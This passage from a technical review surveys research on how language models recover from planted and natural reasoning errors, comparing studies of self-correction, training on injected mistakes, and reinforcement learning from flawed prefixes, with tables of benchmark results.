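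In a simpler experiment, Liao and colleagues took a model's summary of its own correct solution, changed the result by 1 or 10, and used the altered summary as the opening of the model's reasoning. The next word was always "Alternatively", which invites a new approach. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B was right in 94.8% of cases after the correct summary and in 28.5% after the altered one. Qwen3-8B fell from 71.4% to 37.0%. Changing one number in the model's own correct reasoning did far more damage than a wrong step did in von Recum's test. The changed number came at the end of an apparently complete solution, where there was little reason to recalculate it.

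### Self-correction without reasoning training

Ordinary models can also correct planted errors without any cue. In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (Silver, Sun and colleagues, 2025), seven models each wrote the first 100 tokens of a solution. Another model, Llama 3.1 405B, then inserted an error, such as a shifted decimal point or a wrong operation, and the tested model continued from the altered text. In a second version, all the models continued from altered openings written by one other model. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems.

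| Model | No error | Error in its own opening | Error in another model's opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command R7B | 88.0 | 10.8 | 8.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.4 | 43.1 | 46.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 95.1 | 41.8 | 39.0 |
| QwQ 32B Preview | 95.2 | 66.4 | 24.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 96.4 | 89.3 | 87.0 |

Only QwQ and R1 in this table were reasoning models, but Llama and Qwen still recovered in about four cases out of ten. In one of these cases, the planted error changed a worker's overtime rate from 1.2 to 1.5 times her normal pay. Llama calculated with 1.5, then wrote that the problem gave 1.2 and redid the calculation.

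QwQ recovered much less often from another model's opening than from its own, but R1 did not. Silver and colleagues read QwQ's answers and concluded that the unfamiliar style kept it from checking itself as it usually does. Paraphrasing did similar harm in von Recum's test.

Some ability to recover appears even earlier, during pretraining on general text. In *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training*, Shah and colleagues (2025) tested 40 partly trained versions of OLMo-2, an open model family in sizes of 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters, on six sets of problems in arithmetic, logic, code and general knowledge. For each set, they collected solutions with planted errors and solutions the models had got wrong, and added "Wait," to the end of each solution.

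Models recovered from planted errors at least once in 231 of the 240 combinations of model version and problem set, and from their own errors at least once in 154. One recovery is a very low bar, since one of the planted sets had 9,070 items, so the trends are more informative. Accuracy with planted errors rose steadily as pretraining went on, with an average correlation of 0.76 between accuracy and the logarithm of the computing power used. For the models' own errors, the average correlation was only 0.36. The models did get better at pointing out their own errors, with a correlation of 0.72, but they improved much less at correcting them.

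Shah and colleagues also worked out how "Wait," helps with planted errors. They found that accuracy after this cue closely followed

r × a + (1 − r) × b

where r is the share of answers in which the model acknowledges a mistake, a is its accuracy after the stronger cue "Wait, I made a mistake", and b is its accuracy with no cue when it doesn't mention a mistake. A model that acknowledged an error did about as well as one whose prefix already admitted it. "Wait," therefore helps by making acknowledgement more likely.

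These versions of OLMo-2 had not been trained with rewards or on their own attempts, so some recovery can appear without such training.

### Are planted errors too easy?

A planted error is often something the model would almost never write. For example, a strong model may give "74" a probability of one in a million after "7 × 12 =". Such an unlikely token is easy to detect, whereas the model's own mistakes are tokens it gave a high probability. Silver and colleagues acknowledge that the errors they planted may have made recovery artificially simple, and suggest inserting wrong continuations that the model gives a high probability.

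Results on natural errors support this concern. Tsui collected mistakes that models had made and left uncorrected, then presented them to the same models in a user's message. The models corrected only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. In Yang's test, R1's students had great trouble recognising wrong solutions generated by a smaller student trained on the same traces.

But natural errors differ from planted ones in the problems they come from, as well as in who made them. Researchers usually collect natural errors from problems the model has failed, which tend to be hard. Shah and colleagues kept only the problems that every tested version of the same size got wrong. Low recovery may then mean that the model can't solve the problem at all.

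A fairer comparison would use problems that the model usually solves. One could sample the egg problem a thousand times, collect the attempts in which the model wrote 74 on its own, and have it continue many times from just after the error. One could then compare how often it recovers with how often it does so after an experimenter inserts a number that it almost never writes. If it recovered less often from its own 74, tests with planted errors would overstate how well it recovers from its own mistakes. The same doubt applies to training on planted errors.

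### When the model ignores what it has written

A correct answer doesn't prove that the model corrected the planted mistake. After "7 × 12 = 74. 74 − 29 =", it might write 55 because it had worked out the answer without relying on the written steps. As Tsui mentions, Lanham and colleagues planted mistakes in 2023 to measure whether a model's conclusion is consistent with its steps. A right answer after a wrong step counts as a success in a test of recovery, but in a test like theirs it suggests that the steps didn't determine the answer.

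Shah and colleagues count every correct answer that doesn't acknowledge the error as "implicit reflection". This makes their scores easy to calculate, but it includes cases in which the model ignored the error. They separately report correct answers that explicitly acknowledge the error, and on arithmetic these account for most of the gains from further pretraining.

Other results show that models do use the planted text. Silver's models lost more than half of their correct answers, and changing one number brought R1-Distill-Qwen-7B down from 94.8% to 28.5%. In von Recum's test, doubt rose sharply after misleading changes, which also shows that the models reacted to the inserted text.

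Trace length also hints at how models respond to the planted error. A model that restarted after every wrong step would lengthen its traces by about 50% on average over the five positions, but most of von Recum's models added only 9% to 20%. They must usually have repaired the error locally or passed over it. Researchers can't distinguish these from final answers alone. They would have to check whether the wrong value reappears in later steps and whether the model explicitly replaces it.

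### Size or training?

Larger models usually recover better, and the models with the most advanced training are often also large. R1 had by far the highest recovery rate in Silver's test, but it was also by far the largest model, so the comparison can't show how much of its advantage came from RL rather than its size. Silver and colleagues did not compare different sizes within one model family.

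QwQ 32B Preview recovered from errors in its own opening more often than Llama 3.3 70B, despite having fewer than half as many parameters. The Llama students trained to copy R1 had much smaller blind spots than ordinary Llama models of the same size. Training therefore matters, but the second comparison is evidence that copying R1 helps, not that RL does.

Von Recum and colleagues also tested how well models find the first wrong step in a given solution. QwQ-32B, which was trained with RL, averaged 74% over five kinds of task, compared with 56% for R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a model of the same size trained to copy another model's reasoning. The gap may not be due to RL, because their training also differs in other ways. The test covers only part of recovery, since the models had to find an error in someone else's solution but not correct it.

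A comparison in LaBoR suggests the opposite. Two models that other developers had trained further from R1-Distill-Qwen-32B lost 9.4 and 9.5 points after a wrong opening, while the original lost 3.7. But they solved more problems without the opening, so their scores had further to fall, and the difference is about three problems. A convincing test of training methods would start from one base model, match the students' accuracy on problems without planted errors, and compare their recovery from the same errors.

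## Why learning to fix planted errors may not teach a model to fix its own

A developer who wants a student to recover from mistakes can plant mistakes in its training traces and follow each one with a correction. This takes far fewer resources than RL, because a program can add any number of errors to existing traces. The idea comes from robotics, and it has had mixed results in language models. In the most direct test, students learned to fix planted errors but fixed far fewer of the kind they make themselves.

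### Pushing the car off course

As in the kart experiment, a driving model trained to copy good drivers gets few examples of how to get back on course. One remedy is to disturb the demonstrator, for instance by nudging the steering while a person drives, and record how they correct it. Another is to alter the camera images so that the car appears off-centre, and train the model to steer towards the middle.

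Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, took inspiration from a self-driving system that Goff and colleagues described in 2025. At first the system learned only by imitating correct driving, and on a real car it drifted until it straddled the lane boundary. Goff's team reduced the drift by using a learned simulator of the road to randomly shift the camera's position during training, and by training the system to return to the lane.

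Artificial disturbances suit driving because the right response depends on where the car is and hardly on how it got there. Steering back is also easy, and it is a different action from whatever caused the drift. But to correct "7 × 12 = 74", a student model has to redo the same multiplication it got wrong.

### Planted errors in multiplication and Sudoku

Wu and colleagues trained three small models, with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, from the Qwen2.5, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2 families to multiply four-digit numbers step by step and to solve 4 × 4 Sudoku puzzles. For each model and task, they trained one student on clean traces only and another on a mixture in which 20% of the traces had one to four planted errors at random steps.

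At each of these steps, a program inserted a wrong step and the sentence "Ah! I made a mistake" before the correct step. In the egg problem, the trace would read "7 × 12 = 74. Ah! I made a mistake. 7 × 12 = 84." The loss excluded the wrong step, so training did not make 74 more likely, but the step stayed in the prefix the student was given.

The researchers designed the planted errors to resemble real ones. They inspected the mistakes of models trained on clean traces, then wrote a program that produced similar mistakes, such as a forgotten carry or one wrong digit. To test the resemblance in multiplication, they took 100 faulty traces from each clean-trained student, cut each trace just before the first wrong step and had the program generate 10,000 errors at that point. These included the student's exact error in 95.3% of cases for Qwen, 99.0% for Gemma and 96.0% for Llama. The researchers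 did not report this test for Sudoku.

Planted errors improved multiplication accuracy by less than 5 points. In Sudoku, Qwen and Llama gained about 10 points and Gemma gained nothing.

Wu and colleagues then measured recovery directly. They cut traces just after the first error and asked the students trained on planted errors to continue from there. The program had planted some of these errors, and the student trained on clean traces had made the others. The researchers counted an error as recognised if the student next wrote that it had made a mistake, and as corrected if the following step was right.

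- Qwen recognised 94% of planted errors in Sudoku but only 8% of the natural ones.
- Gemma's recognition rate in multiplication fell from 83% to 20%.
- Qwen recognised 100% of planted errors in multiplication and 78% of natural ones, but its correction rate fell from 99% to 40%.

When Qwen failed to correct a natural error in multiplication, it repeated the original mistake 25% of the time. Neither sampling tokens more randomly nor giving the correction more weight in training significantly changed its results.

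The natural errors came from a twin trained on clean traces, not from the tested student itself, but the twin is a close substitute because the two students share a base model and a task. The Sudoku figures should be read with more caution, because a move counts as wrong unless the cell has only one possible digit. A lucky guess at the right digit therefore counts as an error, even though failing to recognise it does no harm.

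Another reason the gain in multiplication is small is that Qwen already solved 92% of the problems after training on clean traces. Even if each failed attempt contained only one mistake and Qwen corrected 40% of these mistakes, its accuracy would rise by only about 3 points.

### The same error in a different place

If planted errors include nearly all the natural ones, it is surprising that students respond so differently to the two kinds. A language model has no record of whether it generated its prefix, so given the same question and text, it assigns the same probabilities to the next token whether "74" came from the model or from a program. The difference must therefore come from which errors occur in which places.

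Wu and colleagues also argue that a model's own errors depend on context, and that the student models learned to correct the kinds of errors that were planted but not the ones they tend to make themselves.

The coverage check does not rule out this explanation. It tested whether the program could produce the student's error at the step where the student had made it, but in training the program chose its steps at random. Suppose, using invented rates, that a trace has ten steps, and the student gets each of nine steps wrong once in a thousand attempts and the tenth, a difficult sum, once in five. Random planting puts a tenth of the errors on the difficult sum, but about 96% of the student's own errors occur there. The program could reproduce every natural error and still give the student mostly easy corrections.

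A student model can easily repair an error planted on an easy step, because it only has to write what it would have written anyway. When it makes its own error on a difficult sum, it may still give the wrong number the highest probability, and so write it again after writing that it made a mistake. Wu and colleagues suggest that their students may have learned separate processes for calculating and checking a step, without learning to use the result of the check to change the calculation.

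They also considered whether checking was too hard. Checking a sum takes about as much work as doing it, whereas checking a Sudoku move only requires looking along a row, a column and a box. The larger Sudoku gains in two models fit this idea. But Qwen's recognition of natural errors was worst in Sudoku, so the difficulty of checking can't be the whole explanation.

### Planted errors in pretraining

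Ye, Xu and colleagues had obtained much better results a year earlier in *Physics of Language Models* (2024). They trained models from scratch on program-generated, school-style word problems. All calculations used small whole numbers, so the main remaining mistake was starting to calculate a quantity before its inputs were known. In the egg problem, a model would make this mistake by starting to calculate the number of eggs left over before it had worked out how many the café bought.

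A program created the "retry data" by inserting such false starts before some steps and following each one with a marker meaning "go back" and then a correct step. The retry rate is the chance of a false start before each step. Most models trained on the same number of tokens, so those trained on retry data saw fewer problems. The table gives average accuracy over four sets of problems, including some that needed more steps than any in training.

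| Training | Retry rate | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining without errors | 0 | 91.8% |
| Pretraining on retry data | 0.2 | 96.2% |
| Pretraining on retry data | 0.5 | 97.5% |
| Pretraining without errors, then adjusting a small set of added weights | 0.2 | 85.2–92.9% |
| Pretraining without errors, then adjusting all weights | 0.2 | 96.9% |

The gain was largest on long problems. On one set of problems that took 23 operations, accuracy rose from 78% to 94%, though the training problems had taken at most 15. Excluding the false starts from the loss made little difference. At a retry rate of 0.2, the models went back fewer than 0.3 times per problem on average, so training on errors had not made them error-prone. Because each step had several possible false starts, the correct step usually remained the most likely one.

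Ye and colleagues did not measure recovery by cutting solutions at the models' own errors, as Wu and colleagues did. Higher accuracy on text that the models wrote themselves is indirect evidence of recovery. Retry data may also have helped the models avoid false starts by training them to distinguish quantities that are ready to be computed from those that aren't.

One measurement by Ye and colleagues does separate a model's own errors from others. They added a small detector to a model trained only on correct solutions, and it could tell with 99% accuracy whether a quantity was ready to compute. Just after the model's own false starts, it detected the problem only about 60% of the time. They take this as a sign that models often register their mistakes, but a detector with almost perfect average accuracy still missed about 40% of the errors that mattered. Using the detector to make the model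 retry raised accuracy on one of the hardest sets only from 78% to 80%.

False starts are easier to repair than wrong sums. The model abandons the step before calculating anything, so no wrong number enters the prefix, and it can pick another quantity instead of repeating a calculation it got wrong. There are also far fewer possible false starts than possible wrong numbers, so randomly planted false starts can more easily match the model's own where they occur.

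Training on planted errors could help even when some of them were not errors. Ye and colleagues also inserted the opening of a randomly chosen later step, which was sometimes a valid next step. This raised average accuracy to 95.5% at a retry rate of 0.1 but lowered it to 74.6% at 0.5.

### Marking a wrong step and searching again

In *Step Back to Leap Forward*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) planted errors in solutions to Countdown, the number game that Gandhi and colleagues also used. They fine-tuned two Llama 3.2 models on 500,000 examples. Half were correct solutions, and half were partial solutions followed by one bad step and a marker meaning "backtrack". The bad step was an unhelpful move, a wrong calculation or the use of a number the puzzle did not provide. As in Wu's experiment, they excluded the bad step from the loss.

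The percentages below are for puzzles with familiar targets but new combinations of numbers.

| Training data | How the model answered | 1 billion parameters | 3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct solutions | One answer, most probable tokens | 28.6 | 34.0 |
| With planted errors | One answer, most probable tokens | 28.9 | 27.6 |
| With planted errors | 32 candidates, without backing up | 70.7 | 60.2 |
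| With planted errors | 32 candidates, backing up one step | 73.5 | 64.1 |

Training on planted errors barely helped the smaller model in a single pass and made the larger one worse. Results improved when a search program sampled many candidates, set aside those with the backtrack marker and chose the one the model gave the highest probability from the rest. Backing up from a marked step and retrying added 3 to 4 points.

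This is some evidence that the models recognised errors in their own output, because they generated the candidates themselves. The published comparison lacks a fairer baseline, which would sample 32 answers from the model trained on correct solutions and choose among them by probability in the same way. The evidence that the models can correct errors within a continuous trace is weaker. Every planted-error example ended at the marker, so the models had no practice in continuing after it.

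Yang and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on correct solutions that the search had found. After one round, the smaller model's accuracy in a single pass rose by about 40 points. This gain followed training on the model's own solutions, filtered by an answer check, rather than on planted errors.

### Errors that models made themselves

Two 2026 studies used errors that models had made instead of planted ones. In *LogicTrack*, Hu, Yang and colleagues (2026) had models solve logic problems one step at a time. A second model translated each step into formal logic, and a theorem prover checked whether the step followed from what came before. When a step failed, the first model tried again.

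The researchers turned these records into about 6,000 training examples. Some had no errors, and in the others a rejected step was followed by a backtrack marker and a verified continuation. The fine-tuned models worked without the prover. Average accuracy on eight tests rose from 55.1% to 68.1% for Llama-3.1-8B, from 49.6% to 63.1% for Mistral-7B and from 66.3% to 71.2% for Qwen2.5-7B.

It is less certain that the corrections caused these gains. Hu and colleagues trained a control version of Qwen without backtracking examples, and it did worse on two measures of how many steps the prover could verify. They did not report its accuracy on final answers. In the other two models, the share of reasoning steps that the prover could not verify rose, from 41.5% to 43.2% in Llama and from 37.9% to 46.3% in Mistral, averaged over the eight tests with equal weight.

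Hu and colleagues also do not specify which model made the errors in the training data, so a given student may have been trained on another model's errors. Two worked examples show the fine-tuned Qwen abandoning a bad step of its own and reaching the right answer, but the paper does not measure how often it recovers from its own errors.

*Search, Fail, Recover* (Beresnev, Makharev and colleagues, 2026) uses errors made by the student itself. Its method, Pyligent, first fine-tunes the student on correct solutions. The student then explores from partial solutions, and an exact checker labels the branches that fail. Each failed branch becomes a training example whose target output is an instruction to return to the last good step. The cycle repeats with the updated student, with exploration starting near the end of each solution and moving gradually towards the beginning.

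The clearest result came from a task in which the model had to find a path through a hidden graph, seeing only the exits from its current position. With 300 training examples, a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters solved 3.8% of test graphs when trained on correct paths alone and 76.5% when trained with Pyligent, backtracking about twice per graph. As in Wei and Kim's maze, however, failure was easy to recognise, because a dead end showed no exits.

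On 4 × 4 Sudoku, where the model had to notice its own errors, a larger Qwen3 model improved from 65% to 82% on puzzles of mixed difficulty and from 48% to 66% on the hardest ones. In Blocksworld, which involves planning how to rearrange stacked blocks, success rose from 29.4% to 50.4% according to the detailed results, but by 13 points according to the abstract.

Recovery explains only part of the Blocksworld gain. The Pyligent model was the only one to solve about a quarter of the test problems, and it backtracked on just over 11% of them. It solved the rest without backtracking, perhaps because exploration had also given it more correct steps to learn from.

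When the student backtracks in Pyligent, a program also deletes the failed branch from the prefix and can insert a short note about what went wrong. The student therefore continues from a prefix much like those in its training data, whereas Wu's students had to continue with the wrong step still in the prefix.

### What could explain the different results

| Study | Source of the errors in training | What the student does after noticing an error |
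|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | A program | Repeats the calculation or finds another Sudoku move |
| Ye and colleagues | A program | Starts on another quantity |
| Yang and colleagues | A program | Marks the step; a search program tries again |
| Hu and colleagues | A language model | Writes a new inference |
| Beresnev and colleagues | The student | Chooses another branch after a program deletes the failed one |

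The choice between pretraining and fine-tuning does not explain why some attempts succeeded and one failed. Ye and colleagues recommend including corrections in pretraining, but their models learned equally well from fine-tuning that adjusted all the weights and used as much data as pretraining. Hu and colleagues reported gains after adjusting only a small set of added weights.

The amount of data is also a poor explanation on its own. Beresnev and colleagues needed only 300 graphs, though exploration produced many examples from each. Wu and colleagues estimate that their students trained on about 100,000 planted wrong steps. The number of updates and batch size they list would give only about 20,000, but both figures are far above 300. More data might still have helped with multiplication, where few errors fall on the steps a student finds difficult.

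An external checker helps find natural errors and confirm corrections. It can't be what Wu's student models lacked in training, because the program that planted each error also supplied the right step. During use, a checker or an environment that reveals failure can help a lot, as the results with hidden graphs suggest, but it then does part of the recovery for the model.

Training on the student's own errors is not always necessary, since Ye's planted errors worked. The student's own errors probably matter most when fixing an error takes the same skill the student lacked when it made the error. Planted errors may be enough when the student can recover by choosing a different option. Wu's results fit this pattern only loosely, because a Sudoku solver can also choose a different move, yet Qwen still missed most natural errors.

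The studies also conflict less than their headline results suggest, because they measured different things. Wu's Sudoku experiment would count as a success for two of the three models if judged by accuracy alone. None of the other studies compared recovery from planted and natural errors at the same kind of step, so their models could have a similar gap that the scores don't show.

Wu and colleagues suggest that their findings help explain why RL has been so effective at teaching self-correction, and write that planted errors do not match the performance of RL. However, they ran no RL on either task, so they haven't shown that it would have closed the gap. They also didn't try the simpler comparison of training the student by SFT on its own wrong steps followed by the right ones, partly because training on a model's own errors would require an efficient and accurate checker. For four-digit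 multiplication, an ordinary program could check the steps. If a student trained this way corrected its natural errors as well as RL-trained students do, the benefit would come from training on its own errors rather than from the reward.

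## What reinforcement learning adds to recovery

The usual RL reward depends only on the final answer, so a solution in which the model makes a mistake and successfully corrects it gets the same reward as one without mistakes. RL can still improve recovery because some of the attempts it reinforces include mistakes that the model corrected.

### How a reward for the answer can train recovery

Suppose that the student makes eight attempts at the egg problem and GRPO scores them as before:

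| Number of attempts | Text | Reward | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7 × 12 = 84. 84 − 29 = 55. | 1 | +0.58 |
| 1 | 7 × 12 = 74. Wait, that should be 84. 84 − 29 = 55. | 1 | +0.58 |
| 2 | 7 × 12 = 74. 74 − 29 = 45. | 0 | −1.73 |

After "7 × 12 =", the token 74 gets a score of +0.58 once and −1.73 twice, so on balance it becomes less likely. After "7 × 12 = 74.", the word "Wait" gets +0.58, while continuing straight to the subtraction gets −1.73 twice. The same update therefore makes the mistake rarer and a correction more likely when the mistake occurs. SFT on the sixth attempt alone would make both the mistake and the correction more likely, because there would be no failed attempts to lower the probability of 74.

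This works only if some attempts already recover. If all three attempts with 74 had ended in 45, RL would have made the subtraction less likely without reinforcing anything in its place. The lost probability would go to other things the student might write there, whether or not they were sensible.

A simple model shows when the reward has the most effect. Let q be the chance that the student makes the mistake and r its chance of recovering afterwards, and assume that attempts without the mistake always succeed. The chance of a right answer is then

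1 − q × (1 − r)

If a single parameter sets the log-odds of recovering, the chance of a right answer rises with that parameter at the rate

q × r × (1 − r)

The rate is zero if the student never recovers, and close to zero if it rarely makes the mistake. If the chance of making the mistake (q) is 0.05 and the chance of recovering from it (r) is 0.5, the rate is 0.0125. If every attempt started just after the mistake, q would be 1 and the rate would be 0.25, twenty times as high. Ordinary RL therefore trains recovery less and less as the student gets better at avoiding mistakes, so some newer methods start attempts from a flawed prefix.

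### Fifteen models and a change of subject

Li and Goyal (2025), in *Off-Trajectory Reasoning*, tested how well 15 open reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters recover from a distraction. Some had learned by copying and others by RL. The test has four steps:

1. The model solves a question, and the experimenters keep the first 0%, 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of its trace.
2. The same model begins another question, and they take the first 20% of that trace.
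3. They add the second piece to the first, with the words "Wait. Let me think" in between.
4. The model continues from there, and they check whether it answers the original question.

The main results are for questions that all 15 models had solved in all eight attempts. Average recovery on these was 74.9% in mathematics and 59.1% in coding, where Li and Goyal tested 14 of the models. The table shows scores for nine of the models, in percent.

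| Model | Training | Average on mathematics benchmarks | Recovery, mathematics | Recovery, coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Qwen-1.5B | Copied R1 | 47.5 | 60.6 | 40.6 |
| DeepMath-1.5B | R1-Qwen-1.5B, then RL | 54.8 | 88.0 | 74.6 |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | R1-Qwen-1.5B, then RL | 55.3 | 82.4 | 65.1 |
| OpenThinker3-1.5B | Copied QwQ-32B | 59.2 | 95.2 | 78.2 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Distilled from larger Qwen3 models | 59.9 | 98.4 | 77.4 |
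| LIMO-32B | SFT on 817 examples | 67.3 | 29.3 | – |
| R1-Qwen-32B | Copied R1 | 72.3 | 69.8 | 40.7 |
| QwQ-32B | RL | 80.5 | 79.7 | 47.9 |
| AM-Thinking-32B | SFT on 2.84 million examples, then RL | 82.6 | 33.4 | 43.0 |

AM-Thinking-32B scored highest on the mathematics benchmarks but had the second-worst recovery, while the small Qwen3-1.7B had the best recovery. Benchmark scores hardly predict recovery in this test. Across all 15 models, the correlation between benchmark and recovery scores in mathematics is about −0.2. It is close to zero without AM-Thinking-32B and LIMO-32B, so the evidence that stronger models recover worse comes mostly from these two unusual models.

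Li and Goyal found no consistent advantage for models trained with RL. Comparing R1-Qwen-1.5B with its two descendants is more informative, because all three share the same base model and copied traces. Further RL raised recovery in mathematics from 60.6% to 82.4% in one descendant and 88.0% in the other. Recovery in coding also rose by 24 to 34 points, even though the further RL used mathematics problems.

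But OpenThinker3-1.5B did better than either descendant after being trained to copy 1.2 million examples from QwQ-32B, with no RL of its own. It also recovered more often than its teacher. Qwen3-1.7B is a less clear case of copying, since its family may have been trained with on-policy distillation.

### Guidance that does not help

In a second test, Li and Goyal helped the models instead of distracting them. They chose problems that a model had solved at most once in eight attempts, and began its reasoning with the first 20% to 80% of a stronger model's correct trace. On mathematics problems that met this criterion for all ten tested models, no model solved more than 9.2%.

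With guiding traces, the models solved about 20% to 35% of the problems that each found hard. However, 18.6% of the traces already contained the answer, and models sometimes rejected it and went on to a wrong one. On problems they could already solve reliably without a trace, the models solved at least 98% with one, so unfamiliar text alone does not explain the failures.

Coding scores were higher, at up to 56.4% on a model's own hard problems. But most of this success probably came from information in the guiding trace, because the models often did almost as well when Li and Goyal made them answer after the trace without further reasoning.

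### Why a distraction does more harm than a wrong step

Most models in von Recum and colleagues' test recovered almost every time from a single planted wrong step. Li and Goyal's distraction is much longer, at a fifth of the trace, or 1,200 tokens when the trace has 6,000. But length explains only part of the difference. On questions that Li and Goyal sampled separately for each model, recovery averaged about 51% with the normal distraction and 47% with one twice as long, across the four positions where they tested both.

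Recovery also depends little on whether the distraction is in the model's own style. When the distractions came from five other models, average recovery was 74.4%, almost the same as with the model's own.

The position of the distraction matters far more. Average recovery was 56% when the distraction came at the start, 77% after a fifth of the original trace, and 81% after four fifths. For R1-Qwen-32B, the figures were 21.0%, 70.5% and 88.5%. Models usually begin a trace by restating the question, so a distraction at the start removes that restatement and probably replaces it with a restatement of the other question.

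Li and Goyal tested this explanation by keeping the first paragraph of the original trace in every case. Average recovery from a distraction at the start rose from 56% to 84%, with R1-Qwen-32B rising from 21.0% to 74.5%. The paragraph rarely makes real progress towards the solution, so it probably helps by keeping the model focused on the original question.

The two tests therefore measure different abilities. After a wrong product in the egg problem, the model is still working on the right problem, and any check may expose the error. A distraction may contain no error to find. If the egg trace turns into a correct calculation about a train, checking the calculation will only confirm it, and the model has to notice that it is answering the wrong question. R1's students failed in the same way in Yang's test.

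### A weakness that students copied

Li and Goyal then trained student models to find out where poor recovery comes from. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5 base models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters on traces from one of three teachers: AM-Thinking-32B, QwQ-32B or Qwen3-32B. The teachers had similar benchmark scores, but AM-Thinking-32B recovered far less often than the other two. Every training trace ended in a correct answer.

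Students trained on AM-Thinking-32B's reasoning did about as well as the other students on MATH-500, but after 300 training steps they recovered from distractions significantly less often. The same gap appeared in students with 7 billion parameters. Filtering for correct answers therefore did not remove the weakness. Li and Goyal conclude that it comes from the teacher's style of reasoning, not the correctness of its solutions.

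They did not identify which feature of the style causes it. One possibility is that AM-Thinking-32B seldom refers back to the question, so its traces give student models few examples of returning to the question. Adding such references to its traces, or removing them from QwQ's, would test this.

Another experiment tested the claim behind LIMO-32B, that a few hundred carefully chosen examples are enough to bring out reasoning. Students trained on 600 or 800 examples did not always recover worse than those trained on 8,000 or more, but their recovery varied greatly between checkpoints with similar benchmark scores. A developer who chose a checkpoint by its benchmark score could therefore by chance pick one that recovers poorly.

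### RL after copying has levelled off

The students of AM-Thinking-32B stopped improving after about 400 steps of SFT. From that point, Li and Goyal trained the 1.5- and 3-billion-parameter students with GRPO on about 8,000 mathematics problems. For comparison, they continued SFT to step 500.

RL raised recovery by 15.3–28.9% and benchmark scores by 5.4–7.6%. Li and Goyal write these gains as percentages, but they probably mean percentage points, since the scores are themselves percentages. The gain closed the gap with the other two teachers' students.

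Part of the gain in recovery may come from more reliable problem-solving, since after a distraction the model has to return to its question and solve it. On the questions sampled separately for each model, R1-Qwen-1.5B recovered in 16.1% of cases on questions it had solved once in eight attempts, and in 58.9% on those it had solved every time. But recovery rose much more than benchmark scores in the RL experiment, so better problem-solving is unlikely to explain the whole gain.

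Li and Goyal hypothesize that SFT teaches only what correct reasoning looks like, whereas RL exposes the model to failed attempts and rewards recovery. This overstates the difference for traces like R1's, which can contain mistakes and corrections. The outcome reward also favours recovery only indirectly. The RL problems contained no inserted distractions, so whatever the students learned from their own attempts must have carried over to a different kind of disturbance.

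The experiment switched to text the student wrote itself and, at the same time, introduced a reward to score that text. Another round of SFT on only the student's own correct attempts would have shown how much of the gain depends on failed attempts and their negative scores.

### Starting from a flawed prefix

Other researchers have used RL to train recovery on purpose. In 2024, Kumar and colleagues introduced SCoRe, which uses RL to train a model to correct its answers over several turns. *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play* (Li, Tadiparthi and colleagues, 2026) describes SCoRe as a response to two problems with fine-tuning on a fixed set of corrections: a mismatch between the training data and the model's own behaviour, and a collapse during training. Newer methods train recovery within a single trace.

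*Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* (Kim, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) addresses training on problems that a model rarely gets wrong. R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B attempted each of 7,500 mathematics problems 128 times. It solved 2,455 of them every time and another 2,147 between 121 and 127 times. With 16 attempts per problem in training, most groups of attempts on these problems contain no failure, so every attempt's score relative to the group's average is zero.

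One method takes a rare failed attempt at each of 2,147 problems and cuts it at nine points, from 10% to 90% of its length. For each problem, it keeps the prefix that gives the model a success rate closest to 50%, where rewards vary most. RL then starts every attempt at that problem from that prefix.

Reinforcement learning (RL) on prefixes of failed attempts raised average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks from 40.6% to 44.5%. Ordinary RL on the same problems reached only 40.7%, and RL on an equal number of harder problems reached 44.0%. Cutting every failed attempt at its halfway point, instead of searching for the best prefix, gave 44.3%.

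To measure recovery, Kim and colleagues used 131 test problems on which each model sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed. Each model continued from the first 30% of one of its own attempts, either wrong or right. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | From the question alone | After a wrong opening | After a right opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 50.3 | 38.3 | 70.3 |
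| Ordinary RL, same problems | 51.9 | 38.8 | 68.4 |
| Ordinary RL, harder problems | 53.1 | 36.2 | 72.2 |
| RL from selected failure prefixes | 53.4 | 46.9 | 65.5 |
| RL from failures cut halfway | 52.9 | 49.6 | 65.2 |

A wrong opening lowered the original model's accuracy by 12.0 points, but lowered the accuracy of the model trained on selected prefixes by only 6.5. Ordinary RL on harder problems improved accuracy when the model started from the question alone, but made it easier to mislead, with a drop of 16.9 points after a wrong opening. Higher accuracy after RL therefore doesn't reliably indicate better recovery. The comparison is slightly uneven because each model continued from its own failed attempts, some of which may have been harder to repair than others.

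Despite the improvement, the model trained on selected prefixes benefited less from a right opening than the original model did. A right opening raised its accuracy by 12.1 points, compared with 20.0 for the original, and it was 4.8 points less accurate than the original when both were given one. Every prefix in its training had led to failure at least once, so the model may have learned to rely less on its opening without learning to tell good openings from bad.

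The training prefixes also go out of date as the model improves. After 600 steps, further training on them brought no gain, but training on prefixes from the updated model's failures raised the average from 44.5% to 45.0%.

### Mistakes from a weaker model

*DenoiseRL* (Xu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) takes the flawed prefixes from a weaker model. A 1.5-billion-parameter model writes wrong solutions, and Qwen3 base models with 4 and 8 billion parameters learn by RL to reach the right answer from the openings of those solutions. The update excludes the prefix tokens, as Wu's training excluded the planted errors.

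The share ρ of the wrong solution that the student sees starts at zero and changes separately for each problem:

new ρ = ρ + 0.2 × (a − 0.75)

where a is the share of the latest 16 attempts that succeeded. The student sees more of the wrong solution when it recovers in over three quarters of attempts and less when it recovers in fewer, up to a maximum of half.

DenoiseRL raised average accuracy on five reasoning benchmarks by 1.9 to 2.6 points over ordinary RL. In ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks, a 7-billion-parameter model trained with DenoiseRL completed 88.1% of tasks in unfamiliar settings, compared with 79.9% after ordinary RL. Math models trained to continue from prefixes of the weak model's correct solutions did worse than those trained with ordinary RL, so the use of prefixes alone does not explain the gain.

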